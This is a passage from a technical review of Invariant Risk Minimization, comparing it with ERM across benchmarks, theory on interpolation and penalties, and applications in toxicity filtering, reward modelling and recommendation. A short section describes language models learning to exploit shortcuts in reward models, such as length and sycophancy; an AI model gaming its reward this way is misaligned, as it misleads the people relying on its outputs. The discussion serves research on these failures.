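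The two benchmarks gave different results on which validation data to use. In DomainBed, training-domain validation gave better results than leave-one-domain-out validation. In WILDS, choosing ERM's settings on new groups instead of known ones raised accuracy on Camelyon17 from 65.8% to 70.3%, and made little difference on most other data sets. Koh and colleagues suggest that the larger number of groups in WILDS may be one reason for the difference between the benchmarks. DomainBed's domains are few and very different from each other, so accuracy on sketches may not predict accuracy on photographs well.

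*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* concludes that an algorithm is incomplete without a strategy for choosing its settings. This is a serious gap for IRM because its performance depends heavily on the penalty weight.

### Intensive care and chest X-rays

Medicine is a natural use for IRM, since a model trained at one set of hospitals often has to work at another. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on two such problems. Its main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

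The first task was to predict deaths in hospital from the first 48 hours of intensive care records for 30,680 patients. The training groups were three regions of the United States, and the test group was the South. With settings chosen on the training regions, ERM scored 0.879 and IRM 0.870, a difference within the variation between runs. When Zhang and colleagues then raised the penalty weight, the invariance methods performed worse, and the best results came from settings that amounted to ERM.

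This result shows that a strong penalty can hurt performance when there is little to gain from it. The South was probably not a new environment in any important sense, because a model trained only on southern patients scored 0.852, lower than ERM trained on the other regions. IRM had hardly any shift to correct, so it could only remove useful information.

The second task did involve a substantial shift. Models learned to detect pneumonia from two American collections of chest X-rays, and the test images came from a hospital outside the United States. A model trained on that hospital's own data scored 0.841, while models trained on the American data scored 0.718 with ERM and 0.711 with IRM. IRM therefore recovered none of the performance lost to the shift. Two training groups may be too few to reveal what differs between hospitals.

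Zhang and colleagues also added artificial shortcuts to the intensive care data. In one version, the shortcut was a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. In the hardest setting, the copy was wrong for 0%, 10% and 20% of patients in the three training regions, and for 90% in the test region. It was wrong for half the patients in the validation group, so it carried no information there.

| AUROC with the planted variable | ERM | IRM |
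|---|---|---|
| Settings chosen on the training regions | 0.305 | 0.347 |
| Settings chosen on the validation group | 0.678 | 0.733 |

Without the planted variable, ERM scored about 0.87, far above the best score with it. Changing the validation data improved the score by 0.37 to 0.39, whereas switching from ERM to IRM improved it by only about 0.05. When the copy was wrong for 40%, 50% and 60% of patients in training, ERM gained little by relying on it, and the two methods scored about the same.

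Other planted shortcuts gave IRM no clear advantage. In one test, Zhang and colleagues selected patients so that far more men than women died in the training regions and the reverse was true in the South. Without gender as an input, ERM scored 0.766 and IRM 0.760. With gender included, both scores fell to about 0.65. Zhang and colleagues suggest that real shortcuts are subtler than these and often involve many variables, which would make them harder for IRM to isolate.

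They also point out that a hospital with its own labelled records can train a model on them, an option that benchmarks usually ignore. In almost all of their experiments, a model trained this way did better at that hospital than any of the methods that had to generalise from elsewhere.

### A comparison from 2026

The WILDS and DomainBed figures come from networks that are small by current standards, and network size also affects how well IRM works. More recent tests with fewer environments give similar results. In *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)*, Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez (2026) included IRM among the baselines for their new method. They used a standard image network and tuned each method with 20 random trials, as in DomainBed.

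They tested new conditions with Spawrious, a set of synthetic dog pictures in which each breed tends to appear against certain backgrounds. These backgrounds change between training and test. Each breed moves from one background to another in the easy version, while several backgrounds change at once in the hard version.

| Accuracy (%) | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Spawrious easy, average | 91.0 | 93.0 |
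| Spawrious easy, worst group | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| Spawrious hard, average | 77.4 | 64.7 |
| Spawrious hard, worst group | 54.9 | 35.2 |

IRM's small gain on the easy version is within the variation between runs for the worst group, but its loss on the hard version is much larger than that variation. CORAL and two other methods that match features across environments scored about 77% on average on the hard version, close to ERM, so the problem seems specific to IRM. This resembles the results on iWildCam and RxRx1, although Spawrious has neither many groups nor many classes.

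On Waterbirds, Medina and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 23.7% for ERM and 84.4% for IRM. But they sampled equally from the environments for IRM and at random for ERM. The other five comparison methods with balanced sampling scored between 84.7% and 86.0%, so the sampling probably explains most of the gain, as it did for toxic comments. They did not run ERM with balanced sampling, so their results don't show how much the IRM penalty added.

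### Whether the benchmarks contain the right kind of shift

IRM can only help if some feature's relationship to the label differs between training groups. A poor result on a benchmark without such a feature would be weak evidence about the method's value elsewhere.

The shifts in WILDS reduce accuracy. Koh and colleagues checked this by moving some data from the test groups into the training set. On RxRx1, this raised ERM's accuracy from 29.9% to 39.8% with the same total amount of training data. On FMoW, it raised accuracy in the worst region from 32.3% to 48.6%. The original losses were therefore not just due to harder test data. But they could come from covariate shift, under which IRM has no advantage over ERM.

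Camelyon17 seems close to this case. Hospitals stain their tissue slides differently, and earlier research identified staining as the main source of variation in these data. Half of the images in each split show tumours. If that balance also holds roughly within each hospital, the shade of the stain barely predicts the diagnosis, and IRM has no shortcut to find. Methods that vary the colours of the training images address these staining differences directly, and they closed the gap on a related version of the data set.

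The molecule dataset probably has a similar problem. The proportions of active molecules are much the same in the training and test families, and Koh and colleagues conclude that the molecules differ mainly in structure. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* similarly states that in all its datasets except Colored MNIST, the domain changes the images but probably not the correct label for a given image.

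iWildCam does contain a shortcut, but one that IRM is poorly suited to remove. The same animals return to the same places, so a network can learn to recognise a camera by its background and then guess the species that are common there. Each background occurs at only one camera, so no other camera can contradict the association. Within each camera the guesses have the right probabilities, and making them more or less confident would not improve them. The IRM penalty for this shortcut is therefore zero, even though it is useless at a new camera.

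On Amazon reviews, ERM's accuracy ranged from 12% for some reviewers to 100% for others, a much wider range than chance would produce. Koh and colleagues note that some people's reviews may give little indication of their ratings. If reviewers also use the same words for different ratings, a strict invariance constraint would reject useful features along with misleading ones.

PovertyMap may come closest to what IRM was designed for. The task is to estimate wealth from satellite images of African villages. Metal roofs are a sign of wealth in Kenya and Uganda, where poorer households have thatch, but Koh and colleagues point out that such roofs could indicate poverty elsewhere. Roads and nearby crops may be more reliable signs. Still, IRM's correlation was 0.43, against 0.45 for ERM. The 13 or 14 training countries differ in climate, farming and building styles all at once, so the data may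 not be enough to show which signs hold everywhere.

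## Studies of large networks and of how the penalty is optimised

A large network can usually fit every example in its training set, even those with wrong labels. Interpolation means fitting the training set perfectly, and an over-parameterised network has more than enough parameters to do so. When a network's training loss is almost zero, its IRM invariance penalty is also almost zero, whichever features it uses.

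### Why a perfect fit removes the penalty

The IRMv1 penalty measures whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in some environment. If the loss is squared error and every prediction equals its label, no scaling can help, so the penalty is zero. With logistic loss it shrinks towards zero as the network becomes more confident. For an example that the network classifies correctly with log-odds $m$, the derivative is

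$$-\frac{m}{1+e^m}.$$

This is −0.24 at $m=2$, −0.00045 at $m=10$ and about −0.00000004 at $m=20$. If all the examples have log-odds of 20, the penalty in each environment is about two billionths, even when multiplied by a weight of one million.

Colored MNIST shows why a network might then learn the shortcut. Colour agrees with 85% of the 50,000 training labels and shape with 75%, so a network that relies on colour has to memorise 7,500 exceptions, compared with 12,500 for one that relies on shape. After memorising them, both networks have almost no loss and almost no penalty. The IRMv1 objective then does not favour shape, and relying on colour takes less memorising.

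Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, put a number on this effect. Suppose the total training loss is at most $\delta$, and the derivative of the risk with respect to $w$ changes at a rate of at most $L$. Then in every training environment,

$$\big|\nabla_w R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|^2 \le 2L\delta.$$

In the proof, a single gradient step of size $1/L$ lowers the loss by at least the squared derivative divided by $2L$. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the squared derivative cannot exceed $2L$ times the loss.

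With squared error and outputs close to $\pm1$, $L$ is about 2, so a training loss of 0.01 limits the penalty to 0.04 per environment. The effect of a penalty that size depends on its weight. At a weight of 1, the value that most of the WILDS searches selected, it has little effect. At a weight of one million, it could still add 40,000 to the objective, and the bound would keep the weighted penalty under 0.01 only if the loss fell below about 2.5 billionths. The bound therefore explains failures of networks that interpolate, or that train with a weak penalty, better than it explains failures in general.

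Yoshida and Slavakis connect the bound to a lack of diversity among the training environments, because a network can more easily reach a low loss through a shortcut that works well in all of them. But the bound holds for any number of environments, however diverse. If a network fits every example in a thousand groups, its penalty vanishes in all of them.

### When interpolation rules out invariance

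A different penalty might seem to be the answer. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, proved that in some settings no penalty can help, because every method that interpolates the training data must fail. They study linear classification with labels $y=\pm1$ and inputs

$$x = y\,\mu_c + \theta\,y\,\mu_s + \text{noise}.$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the direction of the invariant signal and $\mu_s$ is the direction of the shortcut. The two directions are random and at right angles to each other. The number $\theta$, between −1 and 1, sets how strongly the shortcut predicts the label, and a negative value reverses the relationship. One training environment has $\theta=1$ and the other has some fixed $\theta_2$. A classifier's score is its error at the worst possible $\theta$.

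They prove that for any two sample sizes above 65, there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which the following statements each hold with probability at least 99%:

- A two-stage algorithm that does not always interpolate achieves a worst-case error below any chosen target.
- A simple average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, interpolates the data.
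- Any classifier learned from the data that interpolates with a certain minimum margin has a worst-case error of at least 50%.

An invariant classifier that interpolates exists in this setting, since $\mu_c$ separates the training examples, but no algorithm can reliably pick it out from the other interpolating classifiers.

In very high dimensions, each example's noise points in its own direction. To classify every example correctly with a margin, a classifier has to include a little of each example, and those from the first environment each add some $\mu_s$, which accumulates. Once the classifier's component along $\mu_s$ is at least as large as its component along $\mu_c$, it does no better than guessing for some value of $\theta$.

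The theorem shows that bad cases exist, but does not show that every interpolating network is one. If the two environments are equally large, it covers shortcuts that are absent in the second environment or point the same way in both, and the proof requires the squared strength of the shortcut to be at least 6.7 times that of the invariant signal. Examples with a reversed shortcut could cancel the copies of $\mu_s$, so the proof covers a full reversal in the second environment only if the first environment is more than 4,600 times as large. Wald and colleagues expect the result to extend to nonlinear classifiers but did not prove it.

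Their simulations used 800 examples with $\theta=1$ and 100 with $\theta=0$. With few dimensions, IRMv1, V-REx, Group DRO and two feature-matching methods all had much better worst-case accuracy than ERM. Beyond a few hundred dimensions, all five fitted the training data perfectly and lost their advantage, and IRMv1 became almost identical to ERM. A further proof helps explain this similarity. If the classes are separable and the loss has an exponential tail, as logistic loss does, IRMv1 with a vanishing penalty on the size of the weights converges to the classifier with the largest margin, which is also the known limit of ERM.

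The two-stage algorithm avoids the problem by imposing invariance only when learning two weights, which leaves little room to overfit. For each environment $e$, it first trains a classifier $w_e$ on half of that environment's data. It then uses the other half to learn the weights in the combination $v_1w_1+v_2w_2$, under the constraint that positive examples get the same average score in both environments. With unlimited data, $w_e$ is $\mu_c+\theta_e\mu_s$. If $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.5$, the weights $v_1=-0.5$ and $v_2=1$ satisfy the constraint, and the shortcut term $\mu_s$ cancels to leave $0.5\,\mu_c$.

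Wald and colleagues tried a similar procedure on Waterbirds, penalising the difference between land and water backgrounds in the rate of missed waterbirds. They took features from a fixed network, expanded them at random to between 50 and 2,500 dimensions and trained a linear classifier on top. When trained in one stage, the classifier interpolated at about 1,000 dimensions and above, where the penalty had no effect. With two-stage training, the penalty reduced the gap by about 20% on average at every size. Because the penalty was not IRM's, these results support the general point about interpolation more than any conclusion about IRM itself.

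The first stage is poorly suited to data with many groups, because it needs a usable classifier from each environment. The error guarantee depends on the size of the smaller environment, so it would not apply to thousands of groups with a few examples each.

### Larger networks in practice

In tests, increasing network size had a milder effect than the theory might suggest. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* varied the width of a simple network on Colored MNIST, and nearly all the IRM variants lost accuracy beyond the usual width of 390 units. But when Yoshida and Slavakis increased network size from about 0.3 million parameters to 11.7 million, IRMv1's accuracy fell only from 65.7% to 64.7%, less than the variation between runs. ERM scored 30.9% with the larger network.

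Those runs used all the data in every batch and a penalty weight of one million, and Yoshida and Slavakis chose the settings with data from the test environment. A network that had used colour to help memorise the labels would have scored far lower, so the heavy penalty evidently kept training away from that solution. A network with enough parameters to interpolate will not necessarily do so. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on the network's weights also prevented a perfect fit and similarly helped group DRO.

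### The conflict between loss and penalty

Even without interpolation, gradient descent has to reduce both the training loss and the invariance penalty, which often conflict. Chen and colleagues treat this as multi-objective optimisation. A model is Pareto optimal if no other model improves one objective without making another worse. The standard method of adding the objectives together with fixed weights cannot reach every Pareto optimal model.

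Suppose model A has loss 0 and penalty 1, model B has 0.6 for both, and model C has loss 1 and penalty 0. None is better than another on both counts. With penalty weight $\lambda$, the totals are $\lambda$, $0.6+0.6\lambda$ and $1$. Model B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 1.5, and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.67. No weight meets both conditions, so minimising the total never selects B, even if B is the model we want.

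Pareto IRM starts with ordinary ERM training. It then adjusts the weights of the loss, the IRMv1 penalty and the V-REx penalty at each step to approach a chosen balance between them. In most experiments, the preferences that set this balance were 1 for the loss, $10^{10}$ for IRMv1 and $10^{12}$ for V-REx. The method includes V-REx because it corrects the failure in the two-bit counterexample, where IRMv1 selects a predictor that uses the shortcut.

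On Colored MNIST, Pareto IRM scored 69.2%, compared with 68.6% for V-REx alone, 67.3% for IRMv1 and 65.8% for fixed weights on all three objectives. On a version built around the two-bit counterexample, it scored 83.7%, compared with 82.9% for V-REx alone, 76.8% for IRMv1 and 81.6% for fixed weights. Pareto IRM's complicated optimiser therefore improved on the simpler V-REx penalty by less than one percentage point on each task. Both tasks have two training environments.

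Chen and colleagues also ran experiments on six of the WILDS data sets, so theirs is one of the few optimisation studies with many natural groups. The scores below use each data set's standard measure.

| Data set | Training groups | ERM | Fixed weights | Pareto IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 243 | 30.8 | 26.6 | 27.9 |
| RxRx1 | 33 | 29.9 | 28.7 | 28.8 |
| PovertyMap | 13–14 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
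| FMoW | 11 | 32.3 | 33.7 | 35.5 |
| CivilComments | 4 | 56.0 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 3 | 70.3 | 67.0 | 74.0 |

Pareto IRM beat IRMv1 on all six data sets and ERM on four, but it remained behind ERM on the two with the most groups. Its gains over ERM on PovertyMap and Camelyon17 are within the variation between runs. Its gain on CivilComments is larger than the gain Koh and colleagues got from balanced sampling alone, for which the best result was 69.2%, though the training set-ups may differ.

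On RxRx1, IRMv1 alone scored 8.2 and V-REx alone scored 7.5, yet a fixed combination of the two scored 28.7. It is hard to see how combining two failing penalties could produce this gain. A longer initial period of ordinary training, or weaker penalties, would be a simpler explanation, since either would keep the network close to the ERM solution. If so, better optimisation helped mostly by preventing the penalty from harming performance.

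The same study proposes choosing between trained models by their penalties as well as their validation accuracy. On Colored MNIST, this raised IRMv1's accuracy in the reversed environment from 9.9% to 24.2%, still far below random guessing. On data from four wildlife camera locations, it raised accuracy at the worst location from 35.6% to 37.0% but lowered the average across all four by nearly four percentage points. ERM, selected in the usual way, did better on both measures.

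### Batch size and the choice of test

Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Colored MNIST with all the data in every batch, and most later studies copied them. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* compares this with batches of 1,024 images. With the smaller batches, IRMv1's average accuracy over 19 test environments rose from 67.1% to 68.3%, and the gap between its best and worst environment narrowed from 3.4 to 2.0 points. Across seven variants of IRM, the average rose from 67.0% to 68.4%. Three techniques designed to improve large-batch training raised it to at most 67.6%.

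The paper's explanation is that the randomness of small batches helps training escape poor local solutions. This is compatible with the earlier finding that small batches make the penalty noisy, because a batch of 1,024 split between only two environments still contains about 512 images from each. Sampling noise then adds about 0.0009 to the penalty of a model that uses shape, even with a plain squared estimate, while the true penalty of a model that uses colour is 0.015. If the same batch covered 128 groups with eight images each, noise would add about 3.6 to the penalty for shape, and the true penalty for colour would be only about 1.0. The advice to use small batches therefore applies to data with few environments.

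Small batches also removed most of the differences between methods. The seven variants ranged from 65.4% to 67.9% with full batches and from 67.7% to 68.8% with small ones. Some published improvements over IRMv1 may therefore have come from better optimisation.

The choice of test environment can also change how methods rank. On the usual test, where colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, IRM Game did best of three methods, followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. IRM Game trains a separate classifier for each environment and averages them, while Fishr matches the variance of gradients across environments. The ranking was reversed in environments where colour disagreed with the label less than 40% of the time. IRMv1 also had the best average over all 19 environments, at 67.1%, narrowly ahead of Fishr.

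The runs with more training environments used at most three. Adding an environment with a 15% rate of colour disagreement, between the usual 10% and 20%, lowered IRMv1's average accuracy from 68.3% to 67.1%. Choe and colleagues had found a similar slight decline with environments spaced between fixed extremes. Such a small increase in the number of environments gives little evidence about data with hundreds of groups.

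In other runs, the training environments differed in their mix of classes, digits or colours, as natural groups do. With an uneven mix of digits, IRMv1 lost 3.4 points, but a model trained on greyscale images lost 3.1, so nearly all of the drop came from the harder task. With an uneven mix of colours, IRMv1 lost 2.2 points and the greyscale model lost 1.1.

The paper also introduces a variant, BLOC-IRM, which adjusts a separate copy of the classifier for each environment, averages the copies, and then penalises the derivative of the averaged classifier in every environment. On four image data sets with planted shortcuts, BLOC-IRM beat ERM by about 20 to 25 points, and IRMv1 beat ERM by 19 to 23. On PACS and on VLCS, which combines images from four sources, BLOC-IRM beat ERM by 0.4 points, and IRMv1 was slightly behind ERM. Both tests had three training environments.

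### Two repairs from 2025

Yoshida and Slavakis tried to make up for a lack of diversity by simulating environments outside the range of the training data. If colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other, weights of 2 and −1 describe an environment with 70% agreement, because $2\times80-90=70$. The same idea led to V-REx. Reaching the 10% agreement of the usual test would take weights of 8 and −7, but Yoshida and Slavakis tried no weight below −1 on the image data sets.

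This arithmetic works for averages over the data, but the IRMv1 penalty is the square of an average. The method therefore squares the derivative for each example before averaging. One version then penalises the worst simulated environment, and the other penalises the variance of the new term across environments.

The change has a drawback that their analysis does not address. The new term equals the old penalty plus the variance of the derivative across individual examples, which is the noise from batches of a single example. This does no harm on Colored MNIST, where the term is 0.23 in both environments for a model that uses shape, and 0.49 and 0.28 for one that uses colour. But in the three-variable example it is 400 and 1,600 for the invariant predictor $X_1$, compared with 73 and 148 for the ERM predictor, so the new penalty would favour the shortcut. Extrapolation would make this preference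 stronger. Their simulations keep the noise in the label fixed, so they do not test this case.

In those simulations, with two fairly similar environments, the error in the causal weights fell from 0.80 with IRMv1 to 0.22 with the worst-case version. Some of the gain may come from a heavier penalty, because the search included penalty weights of only 1 and 10, and extrapolation at the strongest setting multiplies the larger of the two environments' terms by 11. With five environments, the error fell from 1.18 to 0.74, but the three runs varied too much for that difference to be clear.

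On images, the variance version did better:

| Data set | Training environments | ERM | IRMv1 | IRMv1 with extrapolation (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 2 | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 |
| Colored FashionMNIST | 2 | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 |
| PACS | 3 | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| VLCS | 3 | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 |

Only the gain on Colored MNIST is clearly larger than the variation between runs. During the last 50 rounds of training on that data set, IRMv1 had a penalty close to zero but lower test accuracy than the new versions, whose penalties stayed higher. This fits the idea that a network can overfit the penalty as well as the labels.

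The second repair is to learn the penalty weight during training. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, build on an interpretation of the IRM penalty as total variation, a measure of how much a function changes over its whole range. They add a small second network that takes the main network's parameters as input and outputs the penalty weight. Training adjusts the second network to maximise the weighted penalty and the main network to minimise the whole objective.

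Raising the weight always increases a positive penalty, so the weight needs a limit. The theory assumes that the parameters have a limited range, on the grounds that a computer can only store numbers up to a certain size. Wang and colleagues also prove that their algorithm converges, but their proof uses steps that shrink so quickly that the total distance is finite. With step lengths of $1/k^2$, for example, each set of parameters can move at most about 1.64 from its starting point. The parameters would therefore converge even if the resulting model were poor.

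The method beat standard IRM on all five data sets where they compared the two, over ten runs each. Three of these have a known number of training environments:

| Task | Training environments | IRM | Total-variation IRM with a trained weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling faces in CelebA (accuracy) | 2 | 76.3% | 79.5% |
| Income from census data (accuracy) | 2 | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| House prices (mean squared error) | 5 | 0.459 | 0.338 |

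Accuracy rose by two to three points on the other two, a simulation and a land-cover task with satellite data. On two further image tasks, only versions that infer the environments from other variables were tested. In predicting house prices, a version that inferred environments from the year of construction had an error of 0.262, lower than the version given five fixed decades, which suggests that the choice of groups affects the error.

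The comparison does not include ERM, which is a serious omission because ERM beats standard IRM on many natural data sets. A method can therefore improve on IRM by several points and still do no better than ERM. None of the tests with a stated number of environments used more than five.

### Retraining only the last layer

Others argue that most of this effort goes into the wrong part of the network. *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024) cites Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) and Rosenfeld and colleagues (2022), who argued that ERM may already learn good enough features. A network trained on cows and camels might represent both the animal and the background, and make mistakes only because its last layer gives the background too much weight. One could then keep the features and retrain the last layer on data where the background does not predict the animal.

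This would avoid several of the difficulties above. A last layer with 512 inputs and one output has 513 parameters, compared with millions in the whole network, so it is less likely to interpolate and needs less data. The second stage of Wald and colleagues' algorithm uses the same principle. Grunenwald and colleagues' text experiments also give it some support. They trained only a linear classifier on fixed features, and IRM recovered much of the accuracy that ERM lost. However, those features came from general pretraining, not from ERM on data with the shortcut.

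Retraining the last layer cannot restore information that the features lack, and missing information was the problem in some of Galstyan and colleagues' experiments. The method also needs data in which the shortcut does not predict the label. Otherwise, the new layer will use the shortcut as the old one did.

### Label noise and memorisation

Even if ERM's features are often adequate, Qiao and Low argue that an invariance method can help when the training labels contain errors and the shortcut is strong. They consider an over-parameterised linear classifier whose inputs include invariant features, spurious features and many irrelevant ones. The invariant features determine the true label, and the irrelevant ones let the classifier memorise any example.

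Let the shortcut match the true label in a fraction $\gamma$ of the $n$ examples, and let a fraction $\eta$ of the labels be wrong. A classifier based on the invariant features has to memorise the $\eta n$ wrong labels. A classifier based on the shortcut has to memorise every example where the shortcut disagrees with the recorded label. The difference between the two is

$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta).$$

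Label noise reduces the extra memorisation that the shortcut requires. With 50,000 examples and $\gamma=0.9$, a model that uses the shortcut must memorise 5,000 more examples if all the labels are correct, but only 2,500 more if a quarter of the labels are wrong.

This matters because gradient descent on such a problem favours the solution with the smallest weights. Memorising and learning a complicated invariant pattern both increase the weights. Qiao and Low prove that if the invariant pattern needs sufficiently larger weights than the shortcut, then with high probability the shortcut solution has smaller weights overall. The required difference is proportional to the expression above, so it shrinks as the labels get noisier. In their simulations, label noise raised the error much more on the minority of examples where the shortcut fails than on the majority, and more data reduced both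 errors.

They trace the advantage of IRM, V-REx and Group DRO to how these methods change the course of training, which makes them less prone to memorise wrong labels. This agrees with the experiments on planted shortcuts, where IRM's advantage over ERM was largest when a quarter of the labels were wrong and sometimes absent when the labels were clean. It is also compatible with the interpolation result if the penalty only delays memorising, because the penalty disappears once a network has fitted every label.

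The advantage did not carry over to real benchmarks. Qiao and Low added label noise to both synthetic and natural data sets, and found no clear evidence that robustness to noise made the invariance methods better than ERM in general. They suspect that strong shortcuts that mislead ERM are less common in practice than in the experiments designed to expose them.

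## Applied studies in language, preference learning and prediction

Researchers have also used invariance methods for practical tasks such as filtering toxic text, recommending products and monitoring oil wells. These studies use between two and 15 environments, most of them large, so they are weak evidence about data with hundreds of small groups. In most studies, researchers tested their own method and chose the data, environments and rival methods. Most have the advantage of dealing with shortcuts that occurred naturally in the data, but Grunenwald and colleagues built their text environments around a known cue.

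### Filtering toxic text

One way to keep a language model from producing toxic text is to generate several responses and keep one that a classifier labels harmless. Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*, point out that such a classifier may be trained on online comments but then applied to a different kind of text. If toxic comments on a forum tend to contain grammatical errors, the classifier may learn to associate good grammar with harmless text. It will then let through toxic text that a language model writes without grammatical errors.

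One study trained classifiers on comments from CivilComments and tested them on text generated by GPT-3, an early large language model. Human annotators labelled about 500 texts from each of two sets of prompts. The first set came from web pages. The second used a template asking for a controversial or hateful statement by someone in a given profession during a heated conversation.

The study compared ERM with V-REx and two feature-matching methods, but not with IRMv1. The researchers tried five ways of dividing the comments into two environments. Three were a random split, a split by date and a split by the number of identities mentioned. For the other two, they trained a classifier on a corrupted version of the data and split the comments by its predictions. One version had the words in scrambled order, and the other kept only metadata about the comment, so any link between the metadata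 and toxicity had to be spurious.

The table gives results for the template prompts. The penalty weight was chosen using either held-out training comments or a sample of the GPT-3 text.

| Method | Loss, F1 (weight chosen on comments) | Loss, F1 (weight chosen on GPT-3 text) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.99, 0.16 | 1.02, 0.14 |
| V-REx, split by identity mentions | 0.99, 0.18 | 0.88, 0.22 |
| V-REx, split by metadata predictions | 1.01, 0.16 | 0.69, 0.18 |

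With the weight chosen on comments, no method improved significantly on ERM for either set of prompts. With the weight chosen on GPT-3 text, V-REx with the metadata split had a significantly lower loss on the template prompts. But that loss was 0.69 (ln 2), the same as for a model that gave every text a 50% chance of being toxic. The F1 score hardly changed, and its standard deviation across runs was 0.11. V-REx seems to have made the classifier less overconfident without making it much better at recognising toxic text.

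Theory gives little reason to expect a large gain from IRM here. Zheng, Shi and colleagues assume that the probability that a given text is toxic does not depend on its source. Under this assumption, called covariate shift, V-REx can still help but IRM has no advantage over ERM.

In another test from the same study, GPT-3 planted a shortcut by adding grammatical errors to toxic comments in the training data and to harmless ones in the test data. ERM's test accuracy was 6%. V-REx reached 16% with its heaviest penalty and environments based on the number of errors.

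### When predictions guide decisions

A shortcut is most dangerous when a person or system acts on the prediction. Suppose a man wears shorts and buys ice cream when it is sunny. A model given data on his clothes but not the weather can predict his purchases fairly well. A system that used this model to sell him ice cream might persuade him to put on shorts, which would not make him buy any more.

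Acting on the prediction breaks the correlation it relies on. A fixed training set doesn't include the effects of the model's own actions, so those actions can take the model outside its training distribution. One result is incompetence, as in the ice cream example. A worse one is that a capable system is effective at pursuing something correlated with its goal instead of the goal itself.

Collecting more data may not help if the common cause remains hidden. Suppose the man wears shorts on every sunny day and on a fifth of cloudy days. He buys ice cream on 80% of sunny days and 10% of cloudy ones, whatever he is wearing. In a town where three quarters of days are sunny, he buys ice cream on 76% of the days he wears shorts. In a town where a quarter are sunny, the figure is 54%. ERM on the pooled data learns an average of these two rates, which is wrong in both towns.

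If the data record the town, an invariance penalty can detect that the relationship is unstable, but it can't provide a good alternative. The man buys ice cream on about 63% of days in the first town and 28% in the second, so a model that ignores his clothes is not invariant either. Invariance methods are also unlikely to resolve confusion about causes in general.

It is unclear how far this problem affects large language models. Their training text contains many explanations of cause and effect, and they may learn from these without acting. Later training on the results of their actions may correct some mistakes, but this training could come too late if conditions change suddenly.

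Developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned a shortcut, the language model will tend to learn to exploit it. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists length and sycophancy among the known biases, and notes that existing remedies generally address one bias at a time.

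*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) shows how such a shortcut can fail in a new domain. The task was to choose the odd one out of five foods. In one domain, four of the foods were always fruit, so "choose whatever is not fruit" was a perfect rule. But with four vegetables and a snack, all five foods fit that rule, so it can't identify the odd one out. A reward model trained only on the first domain often scored about 20% on the others, the same as guessing. The paper's method, DIAL, also used unlabelled data from the new domain and learned the intended rule. This is domain adaptation, so it does not show that a model could generalise to a domain it had never encountered.

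Some systems learn a reward from demonstrations instead of from stated preferences. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) warns that the usual practice of pooling demonstrations can build spurious correlations into the reward. The reward may then fail when the starting conditions change or actions have different effects. Arjovsky and colleagues raised the same objection to shuffling data from different sources.

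Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, apply a penalty like that of V-REx to the language model and leave the reward model unchanged. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the average returns (total rewards) in two groups of examples, training maximises

$$\text{average return} - \beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2).$$

A classifier assigns examples to groups without using group labels, making the difference in returns between groups as large as possible, while the language model learns to reduce that difference. The method also lets the language model move further from its starting point on the harder group. Zheng, Shen and colleagues report that the method outperformed PPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training, on general assistant and summarisation tasks.

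The method changes two things at once, so this comparison does not show how much the variance penalty contributed. The penalty also cannot remove a shortcut from the reward model. If the reward model overrates long answers, the language model can get equal returns by giving long answers to both groups. Because the classifier forms the groups according to their returns, the groups may only separate easy requests from hard ones. In that case, the method is closer in purpose to Group DRO than to IRM.

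### Recommending products

Online shops record what people view, add to their carts and buy. Shops most want to predict purchases, but these are relatively rare, so recommender systems also learn from views and cart additions. This extra data can be misleading, because people look at many things they don't intend to buy. Two recent studies treat kinds of behaviour as environments.

In *RMBRec*, Cai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used three data sets from Chinese shopping sites, two with three environments and one with four. They chose V-REx for their system and compared it with two gradient penalties. The table gives the hit rate, the share of users for whom the item they bought was among the top ten recommendations.

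| Penalty | Taobao (3 behaviours) | TMall (4) | Beibei (3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1321 | 0.1360 | 0.0871 |
| "IRMv1" | 0.1456 | 0.1411 | 0.0913 |
| "IRMv2" | 0.1389 | 0.1304 | 0.0902 |
| V-REx | 0.1462 | 0.1549 | 0.0924 |

V-REx did best on all three datasets, but its lead over "IRMv1" was about 1% or less on Taobao and Beibei. Cai and colleagues write that every variant beat the version without a penalty, but "IRMv2" did worse than that version on TMall. "IRMv2" was the weakest of the three penalties, although it is the closest to the original IRMv1. According to the paper's formulas, "IRMv2" fixes the classifier at 1 and trains only the representation, which is how Arjovsky and colleagues defined IRMv1. The paper's "IRMv1" also trains the classifier.

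The system also makes each user's profile from views or carts resemble the same user's profile from purchases, and this part mattered more than any of these penalties. Removing it lowered the hit rate by 26% to 30%, while removing V-REx lowered the hit rate by 6% to 12%.

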